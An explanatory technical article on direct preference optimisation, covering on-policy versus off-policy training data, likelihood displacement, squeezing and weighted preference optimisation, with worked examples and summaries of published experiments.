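# Direct preference optimisation, off-policy data and online training: do online variants train on what the model itself writes?

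## Responses, states and where training data come from

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example has a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which one somebody preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. DPO appeared in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique used to train the first ChatGPT. Developers now use DPO widely in post-training, the stages that turn a model pretrained on raw text into a usable assistant.

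DPO usually trains on pairs of responses assembled before training begins, often written by other models. In that case, the model learns from text that it would not itself produce. Iterative, semi-online and online variants of DPO instead draw new responses from the model during training, in the hope that it learns more from comparisons among its own responses, including its mistakes, than from comparisons among those of other models. Testing this requires a way to describe which text a model trains on and how far that text is from what the model writes. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions for reward.

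### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens already there, and a sampling procedure picks one. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

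Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and all the tokens before it. The model $\pi$ is a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *state* at step $t$ is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and the *action* is the next token. Each new state is the old one with the chosen token added, so the transition between states is deterministic, as *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains.

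Text generation can also be described more coarsely, with the prompt as the entire state, the full response as a single action, and the episode ending after one step. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning for language models, presents both this description and the token-level one. The original DPO paper derived the method in the coarser terms, and Rafailov and colleagues later derived it again token by token. The difference matters here because, if the prompt is the entire state, any two datasets with the same prompts cover the same states, and the only concern about responses from another model is that they are different actions. In the token-level description, those responses also pass through prefixes that the model in training may almost never reach by itself.

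How often a model reaches a given state depends on all the choices it made earlier in the response. The *occupancy measure* records this. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of the field, define it with a weight for each position in the response. With equal weights, the simplest choice, it comes to

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[ \frac{N_{s,a}(x,y)}{T(y)} \right]$$

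Here $N_{s,a}(x,y)$ counts the steps at which the model was in state $s$ and chose token $a$, and $T(y)$ counts all the steps in the response. The measure $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average of $N_{s,a}(x,y)/T(y)$ over responses the model writes to prompts drawn from the prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Summing $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ over all tokens $a$ gives $d^{\pi}(s)$, the average share of a response's steps that the model spends in state $s$.

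Suppose the only prompt is an invitation and the model always replies in two words. The first word is "Yes" with probability 0.9 and "No" with probability 0.1. After "Yes", the second word is "please" with probability 0.8 and "thanks" with probability 0.2. After "No", it is "thanks" with probability 0.9 and "sorry" with probability 0.1. Each response has two steps, so each step counts for half. The bare prompt has occupancy 0.5 because every response starts there. The state "prompt + Yes" has occupancy 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and "prompt + No" has 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Choosing "sorry" after "No" has occupancy 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005.

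A dataset of replies by another model that declines half of its invitations would have an occupancy of 0.25 at "prompt + No", five times the first model's own. A quarter of the training steps would concern the word after "No", in a state the first model rarely reaches. But if training also pushes the first model to open with "No" half the time, its own occupancy there rises to 0.25 as well, even if what it writes after "No" stays the same. When a model behaves differently in one state, this alters which other states it reaches, and these changes compound in a response of several thousand tokens.

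### From imitation to preferences

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers train a model on prompts paired with finished responses written by people or other models. Training raises the probability of each token given the tokens that precede it in the dataset. The model never continues from a token it generated itself, so every state it trains on comes from the data.

A *preference pair* holds two responses to the same prompt, one *chosen* and one *rejected*. The *labeller* is whatever decides between them, which can be a person, another language model, a scoring model, or a program that checks answers.

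The *Bradley-Terry model*, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that each response has a numerical score $r$ and that only the difference between two scores affects the labeller's choice:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, and a lead of two points wins about 88 per cent. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that because this assumption gives each response a single score, it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

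A *reward model* is a network that estimates these scores. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello et al., 2024) describes the standard training method, which adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The network can then score responses that no labeller has seen, but its accuracy depends on how closely they resemble the responses in its training data.

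*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) puts these parts in sequence. In the three-step outline that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives, developers first train a model that can follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model, and finally let the language model write responses, score them with the reward model and shift probability towards the high scorers. The usual objective for the last step is

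$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises $\pi$ for moving away from a *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. *KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses generated by $\pi$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response, and it grows as $\pi$ assigns more probability to responses that are improbable under the reference model. If the model in the example moved from one "No" in ten to one in two and otherwise stayed the same, its divergence from the original would be about 0.51.

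Both terms of the objective are averages over responses from the policy in training, so RLHF in this form needs fresh responses as the policy changes. The objective also has an exact solution, however:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. If the reward model scores every refusal two points above every acceptance, the share of refusals rises from 10 per cent to about 45 with $\beta = 1$, and to about 86 with $\beta = 0.5$, which sets a weaker penalty for departing from the reference model. DPO starts from this solution and trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or any sampling.

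### On-policy and online

A training response is *on-policy* if the current model produced it, and *off-policy* if it came from anywhere else, including an earlier version of the same model. Training is *online* if new responses are collected after it begins, and *offline* if they are not. These are separate distinctions, though people often use "on-policy" and "online" interchangeably. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with the replay buffer, a store to which each successive policy adds its experience. Training from such a buffer is off-policy because much of the data comes from older policies, but it is also online because collection continues throughout.

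| | On-policy: the current model wrote the response | Off-policy: the response came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Online: collection continues during training** | RLHF that samples a new batch from the current model before every update | Training from a replay buffer that mixes new responses with those of earlier versions |
| **Offline: the dataset stays fixed** | Responses sampled once from the starting model, at the first update only | Preference pairs by other models, assembled before training |

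The preference data for Olmo 3, an open language model, are an example of offline, off-policy data. Lambert reports that the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, both from a different developer. For Tülu 3, an earlier open model, the developers mixed responses from the model they were tuning into a larger pool.

In the lower left cell, a developer samples responses once from the starting model, labels them, and then trains on the result. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts such data as offline RLHF even when the model after SFT wrote the responses. The data are exactly on-policy at the first update, but that update changes the parameters, so from then on the responses come from an earlier version of the model. In the invitation example, nine in ten of the stored responses would still open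 with "Yes" even after the model had started declining half the time.

Strictly, a response becomes off-policy after a single model update, though one update rarely changes the model much. So the distance between the data and the current model matters as well as the on-policy or off-policy label, and it depends on how much the model has changed since it was last sampled.

### Reshaping and support expansion

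Zhao and colleagues organise the whole of post-training around where the training responses come from, which they call trajectory provenance (a trajectory being a response seen as a sequence of states and actions). They then ask what the training does to the model's behaviour. Strictly speaking, a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so they set a threshold $\varepsilon$ and define *effective support* as the state-action pairs whose occupancy reaches it:

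$$\mathcal{E}_\varepsilon(\pi) = \{(s,a) : d^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \varepsilon\}$$

*Support expansion* occurs when training adds pairs to this set. *Reshaping* moves probability among pairs that were already in the set and stay there. Pairs can also drop out, which the survey calls *attrition*.

Whether a change counts as expansion or reshaping can depend on the threshold $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, writing "sorry" after "No" lies outside the effective support of the example model, at 0.005. If training raises the share of refusals to one half, the occupancy of "sorry" becomes 0.025 and the pair enters the set, so the change counts as expansion. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the pair is already in the set, and the same change is pure reshaping. Zhao and colleagues accept that a local change can open up later states in this way, and they offer the framework for comparing methods, not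 for measurement.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Their main comparisons sampled between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question, depending on the benchmark. As a rough measure of a model's support, they counted a question as within it if at least one answer passed. ProRL-1.5B-v2 kept 2,388 questions that its starting model could solve, gained 48 and lost 175. Chance alone would move some borderline questions in and out of this count, but it would produce about as many gains as losses. The trained models were far more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, a ProRL model succeeded 96 per cent of the time at the first attempt, against 12 per cent for the starting model, while both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. Training seems mainly to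 have made correct answers that the starting model could already produce more likely, with some loss of questions it could solve.

Wu and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the same dataset in two ways. SFT kept or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, whereas DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the model's own answers, reduced it on four. This fits the idea that training on outside text widens what a model can do, while training on its own text sharpens what it can already do. But SFT and DAPO differ in their loss functions as well as in who wrote the responses, so we cannot tell which difference caused the effect. The experiment also did not involve DPO, and counting solved questions does not show which intermediate states a model reaches.

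Zhao and colleagues argue that offline preference optimisation is usually off-policy reshaping, meaning that it improves ranking, style and quality among responses the model could already write, but can leave untouched the failures that arise only when the model continues from its own tokens. Online variants use the same kind of label but bring training closer to *learner-generated states*, the states the model reaches when it writes its own responses. On this account, online variants also mostly reshape, because a response the model almost never writes will almost never turn up for comparison.

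The survey bases this claim on the structure of the methods and on earlier literature, with no new experiments. Its argument that offline training reshapes existing behaviour assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are usually ones the model could already produce. That is plausible for pairs sampled from the starting model but much less obvious for pairs like Olmo 3's, and the survey accepts that responses from a substantially stronger model can expand support. It describes its classes as "dominant analytical assignments", not fixed labels. It lists the data for online preference optimisation as mixed or on-policy, but notes that this description fits less well when most of the data stay offline.

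## Why direct preference optimisation is usually off-policy, and what follows

The derivation of the DPO loss shows how the need to sample drops out, and also which responses then escape the training signal.

### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which the optimal policy $\pi_r$ multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. To make the results add up to one, the solution divides each of them by

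$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response to the prompt. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that nobody can calculate the optimal policy precisely without knowing all the available responses. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{51}$ sequences of just ten tokens. The formula therefore describes the best policy but gives no practical way to compute it.

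Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward sum is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting the reward of the rejected response $y_l$ from that of the chosen response $y_w$ therefore cancels $Z(x)$, and what remains contains nothing but probabilities of the two responses. The last step is to replace the unknown optimal policy with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and to adjust it until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible. Developers fit a reward model in the same way. The result is the DPO loss:

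$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the *implicit reward* of a response, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the *margin*.

The RLHF objective averages over responses sampled from the policy itself, $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$, whereas the DPO loss averages over a dataset of labelled pairs, $\mathcal{D}$. For each pair, the loss needs the log-probabilities of both responses under two models. A language model can compute the log-probability of any text from the probability it assigns to each successive token, so the calculation works equally well on its own output, on GPT-4's or on a page of a novel. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025),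 in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count it as an advantage of DPO that it "does not rely on how the samples are generated".

Nothing in the derivation rules out on-policy pairs either. DPO is usually off-policy because fixed datasets are cheap and the loss accepts them.

### Three sources of mismatch

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt and people choose between them. They noted that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets, and they did so in two of their three tasks. The fine-tuned starting model wrote the responses only in the simplest task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used human preferences between outputs of a different, though similarly trained, model. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset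 of 170,000 conversations, each ending with two responses from a large language model unknown to them and a record of which response a person preferred.

The responses in UltraFeedback, another common choice, are further from what most models trained on it would write. The version used in *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) has about 63,000 pairs of responses from models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2, so a 7-billion-parameter model training on them is off-policy from the first update.

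Rafailov and colleagues proposed a remedy for this case. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, the developer first fine-tunes on the chosen responses and uses the result both as the starting point and as the reference:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

In the dialogue experiment they did this with Pythia-2.8B, an open pretrained model. The remedy moves the model towards the data and needs no new responses. But it trains directly on only the preferred response in each pair, so the rejected responses may remain improbable under the model.

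Sampling responses from the starting model avoids all or most of this initial gap. Sampling settings can still introduce a small one. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues sampled from the starting model at a temperature of 0.7 and cut off the least probable tokens, which gives a narrower range of text than the model's full distribution. The larger problem is that these responses appear only as often as the starting model writes them, while training is meant to produce a policy that writes differently. A response that is rare at the start but should be common after training will appear in few pairs, however accurate the labels.

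The model then changes during training, while the dataset stays fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues describe offline DPO as training with a sync interval of $s = \infty$, where the model that writes the responses never receives the new weights. Every fixed dataset becomes stale in this way, and small changes per token can add up to a large change in the probability of a long response. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token in a 500-token response by 0.01 *nats* (units of natural logarithm), making each token about 1 per cent more probable. The total is 5 nats, which makes the whole response $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable. If the changes went up and down at random instead, they would typically add up to about 0.22 nats, and the response's probability would change by about a quarter. Training for a particular tone or length should produce drift that is at least partly in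 one direction.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, considered a reference model that already matches an ideal policy on some prompts but does badly on others. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions about the labelled responses, that if DPO improves the model where it does badly, it must also move the model away from the ideal where it does well. This happens because the margin starts at zero whatever the preferences are, and for almost any set of labels the loss falls when the margin moves away from zero.

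Suppose the reference model writes one response four times as often as another, and labellers prefer the first in 80 per cent of comparisons. The model already matches their preferences, but DPO with $\beta = 1$ raises the ratio to 16:1. Whether this is a fault depends on the aim, since the RLHF objective also multiplies the reference probabilities by a reward factor and would give the same ratio. As training changes how often the model writes each response, pairs sampled from the starting model no longer represent what it writes.

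### What a comparison leaves undetermined

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the model. Training moves the parameters against it:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

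The bracket at the end raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor before it scales the update. It is one half for every pair at the first update, when the model and the reference are identical, then shrinks for pairs that the model orders correctly and grows for those it gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor. The factor depends on how far the probabilities of the two responses have moved relative to the reference, not on how often the model would write either of them, so a pair that the model would almost never produce starts with the same weight as one it produces frequently.

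An example with only three possible responses, A, B and C, shows what this can lead to. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Their true rewards are $\ln 16$, $\ln 4$ and 0, so the model writes the worst response, C, most often. The dataset compares only A with B. Their rewards differ by $\ln 4$, so A wins 80 per cent of the time under the Bradley-Terry model.

With $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when the ratio of A to B has grown fourfold, from 1:3 to 4:3. At that point, the pairs that A won make up 80 per cent of the data and have weight 0.2, while the pairs that B won make up 20 per cent and have weight 0.8, so their effects on the gradient cancel. C does not appear in the loss, so any set of probabilities in which A and B are at 4:3 minimises it.

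Which of these outcomes training reaches depends on how the model stores its probabilities. The simplest case is a table with one adjustable score, or *logit*, per response, which the model turns into probabilities by exponentiating and dividing by the total. Each gradient step then raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. By the end, A's weight has doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, B's has halved from 0.30 to 0.15, and C's is still 0.60. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.95, gives the final probabilities.

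| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| DPO on A and B only | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Another policy with the same DPO loss | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Optimum of the RLHF objective | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1.79 |

The worst response has become more probable. B should have gained a little, because it is much better than C, but it lost to A, so DPO nearly halved its probability. The third policy fits the labels as well as the one DPO found, but its average reward is far below the reference model's. Lanchantin and colleagues note more generally that there is no theoretical guarantee that lowering the DPO loss raises expected reward.

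The preference data do not include a comparison of C with A or B. Zeng and colleagues note that such data do not determine a unique reward function unless the reward of some reference response is known. More comparisons of A with B would give a more precise estimate of the difference between their rewards, but C's reward would still be unknown. In DPO, the penalty for moving away from the reference model does not help either. RLHF averages this penalty over all the responses that the policy writes, so a rise in C's probability from 0.60 to 0.93 would increase it. DPO uses only the reference model's probabilities for responses in the dataset.

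A neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses, unlike a table of logits, so an update on A and B also changes the probability of C. That probability falls if the network represents C much as it represents B. Developers rely on this generalisation whenever they train on a fixed dataset, and it is often good enough, but it can also lower the probability of the response that the labeller preferred.

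### Why the chosen response can lose probability

In the table of logits, A's probability had to rise, because its own logit rises and the total by which the model divides cannot rise fast enough to cancel this. In real DPO runs, though, researchers have repeatedly seen the probabilities of both responses fall. The loss permits this because, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains, the margin grows just as well when both responses become less likely and the rejected one falls further. If the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses go from −100 and −100 to −110 and −130, the margin grows by $20\beta$, even though the chosen response becomes about 22,000 times less probable.

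*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews several explanations, among them an argument that the fall is inevitable. The argument concerns the average change in log-probability over responses from the reference model, which equals a KL divergence with a minus sign:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

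Any change to the model makes responses typical of the reference model less probable on average. But this average includes both chosen and rejected responses, and the rejected ones can account for the whole decrease. In the three-response example, the average change is about −0.09, yet the probability of A doubled. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong for pairs sampled from the reference model. The argument is stronger when the reference model is first fine-tuned on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues proposed, because its distribution then resembles theirs. If the match were perfect, the average log-probability of the chosen responses could only fall.

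However, the effect also occurs without prior fine-tuning. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who named it *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found it both with and without that stage, even for a single prompt and one-word answers. They attribute it to how the network scores possible next tokens. The network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each possible next token has its own list of numbers, its unembedding, and its score depends on how well the two lists match. Changing the hidden embedding to favour one token therefore also changes the scores of all the others.

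Suppose the summary is a single number $h$ that measures how negative the answer should be. "No" scores $h$, "Never" scores $2h$ and "Yes" scores $-h$, so at $h = 0$ the three are equally likely. The labeller prefers "No" to "Never". The score of "No" minus the score of "Never" is $h - 2h = -h$, so the only way to increase this gap is to lower $h$. At $h = -1$, "No" is 2.7 times as likely as "Never", but the probability of "No" has fallen from 0.33 to 0.11 and that of "Yes" has risen to 0.84.

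Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for single-token answers. Writing $\mathbf{W}_z$ for the unembedding of token $z$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the preferred and dispreferred tokens, they showed that the log-probability of any other token changes in proportion to

$$\big\langle \mathbf{W}_z,\; \mathbf{W}_{y^+} - \mathbf{W}_{y^-} \big\rangle$$

apart from a term that is the same for every token. The tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings point in the direction of the difference between the two answers. When the two answers are close in meaning, most of what they share cancels in that difference, and what remains can point towards an opposite.

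To test this, they used prompts from the Persona dataset, each containing a statement for the model to agree or disagree with in one token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens for one pass through the data, then ran DPO on one random prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
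|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

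The biggest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, did little harm because the probability moved to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers, as when training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made "No" more likely. A fall in the probability of the exact chosen text is therefore weak evidence of damage unless we know which answers became more likely.

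For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each step also matter. Razin and colleagues add up these embeddings for each response and compare the totals. Their *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score is the inner product of the chosen and rejected totals, minus the squared length of the chosen total. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts that the probability of the chosen one will fall further. Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the size of the fall, and in the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning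 sign, did not predict the falls.

Their safety experiment matters most for the choice between on-policy and off-policy data, because the model being trained wrote the response pairs. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, each wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs reduced refusals, though it should have increased them. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar falls on prompts held back for testing.

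For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, the model had written two refusals. Training then lowered the probability of one refusal relative to a very similar one, much as with "Never" and "No", and probability moved to compliant answers. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in refusal rates. Adding a fine-tuning term on the chosen responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. DPO on SORRY-Bench's own labelled responses, which various other models had written, also caused no displacement.

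In this experiment the off-policy pairs were safer, probably because their responses differed more clearly. Two samples from a model on the same prompt are often near-duplicates, especially if its behaviour is already consistent, and in this account comparing near-duplicates causes displacement. Sampling from the current model does not remove that risk. However, the experiment used one fixed set of samples from the starting model, so it cannot show whether repeated sampling would have caught the compliant answers as they became common.

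### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced how one training example changes the model's predictions on everything else. For a small step of size $\eta$ on an example $u$, they write the change in log-probabilities on another example $o$ as approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(o)\; \mathcal{K}(o,u)\; \mathcal{G}(u)$$

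The vector $\mathcal{G}$ is the push that the loss exerts on the logits of the training example. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the network links the two examples, and so how much of the push carries over to the other. $\mathcal{A}$ converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. For example, in a network that recognises handwritten digits, training on a 4 also raises the predicted probability of "4" for similar-looking 9s. Their analysis assumes that these links stay fairly stable during training, an assumption they checked in experiments.

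Supervised fine-tuning only trains the model towards the responses in its data, whereas DPO also trains it away from rejected responses. This has a side effect that Ren and Sutherland call *squeezing*. Training against one token raises the logits of all the others, each in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of these gains the most, and less likely ones can lose probability even if they were not rejected.

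At a shared state, such as the choice between A and B, the upward push on the chosen option cancels this side effect, which is why C's logit did not move. But two long responses share states only until their tokens first differ. After that, the rejected response has its own states, where the only direct push is downwards. Suppose one such state has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and we apply one downward step of size 1 to the logits.

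| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After a push against the third token | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| After a push against the first token | 0.88 | 0.107 | 0.011 |

Pushing down the probability of the token that the model almost never writes halves the probability of the second token, which may have been a good one, and makes the most likely token even more dominant. Pushing down the most likely token has a mild effect and spreads probability to the alternatives. Off-policy rejected responses contain more unlikely tokens than text the model has just sampled, which consists mostly of likely ones. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason why on-policy DPO often does better. They caution that the effect is more complicated in full-length responses, where upward and downward pushes interact.

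They tested the account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset and 5,000 from UltraFeedback. On 500 of the prompts they also tracked responses that were not in the training pairs, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses. During DPO the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable, though the rejected one fell faster. The rephrasings also became less probable, and those of the rejected response again fell faster, so the model was learning the intended distinction and it carried over to other wordings.

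To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen responses. Over eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. In the earlier supervised stage, the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves had risen only from −130 to −90. The total for the most likely tokens measures how sharply the model's predictions have narrowed. The tokens don't form a response that the model would write, since each one follows a prefix of the chosen text. Because the narrowing appears even along the chosen responses, whose probability DPO pushes up, some of it has presumably spread through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a model may also begin to repeat phrases as it narrows onto its most likely outputs, which would explain the repetitive text that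 others have reported.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing. It traces the problem to the push against rejected responses, which makes prediction errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and it proposes an optimiser that avoids steeply curved regions. But the two accounts differ about where the probability goes, since squeezing moves it to the most likely alternative. In the experiment with Llama-3-8B, "Yes" was both the preferred token and by far the most likely, so squeezing alone should have raised its probability, which instead fell from 0.99 to 0.03. The similarity between representations seems necessary to explain that fall, although squeezing better explains why off-policy rejected responses are particularly harmful.

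Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune on both responses in each pair before DPO, including the one that DPO will then push down. This makes the rejected response more probable, so pushing it down later causes less squeezing. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned on chosen responses alone, winning 47 per cent of comparisons whether ChatGPT or Claude 3 was the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as judge and 60 per cent with Claude. After six passes, it won 67 and 54 per cent. The gap between the judges leaves the size of the benefit uncertain, but the new procedure won most comparisons under both at every point measured after DPO began.

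The result complicates the original remedy of Rafailov and colleagues, which was to fine-tune the model on the chosen responses first. This brings the model's own writing closer to the chosen responses, but the squeezing account suggests that closeness matters more for the rejected ones. Ren and Sutherland also found that the longer the initial fine-tuning lasted, the more severe the later decline under DPO.

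### Reweighting old pairs

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) leaves the responses and the starting model as they are, and changes how much each pair counts. Zhou and colleagues derive it from an imaginary procedure. Take a prompt, sample two responses from the current model and look the pair up in the existing dataset. If the pair is there, use its label, and if not, throw it away. Repeated indefinitely, this procedure would turn up each stored pair in proportion to the product of its two current probabilities. So there is no need to sample, because multiplying each stored pair's loss by that product has the same effect:

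$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, w(x,y_w)\, w(x,y_l)\, \log \sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)) \,\big], \qquad w(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training treats the weights as constants within each update, so the model cannot lower the loss simply by making its training responses improbable.

The probabilities of whole responses are too small and too variable to use directly as weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes the effect of length. They also divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that point, $\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid \cdot)^2$. If the model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.1, the average is also 0.1, so each token gets a weight of 1. Without this step, text that the model had just written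 would get a low weight wherever the prompt allowed many different responses.

These adjustments make the method workable but considerably weaken the correction. The original formula would multiply the weight of the 500-token response that became 148 times as probable by 148, whereas the geometric mean raises it by only 1 per cent. Practical WPO therefore favours text whose tokens are, on average, fairly probable under the model, but it does not come close to reproducing the frequencies of on-policy sampling.

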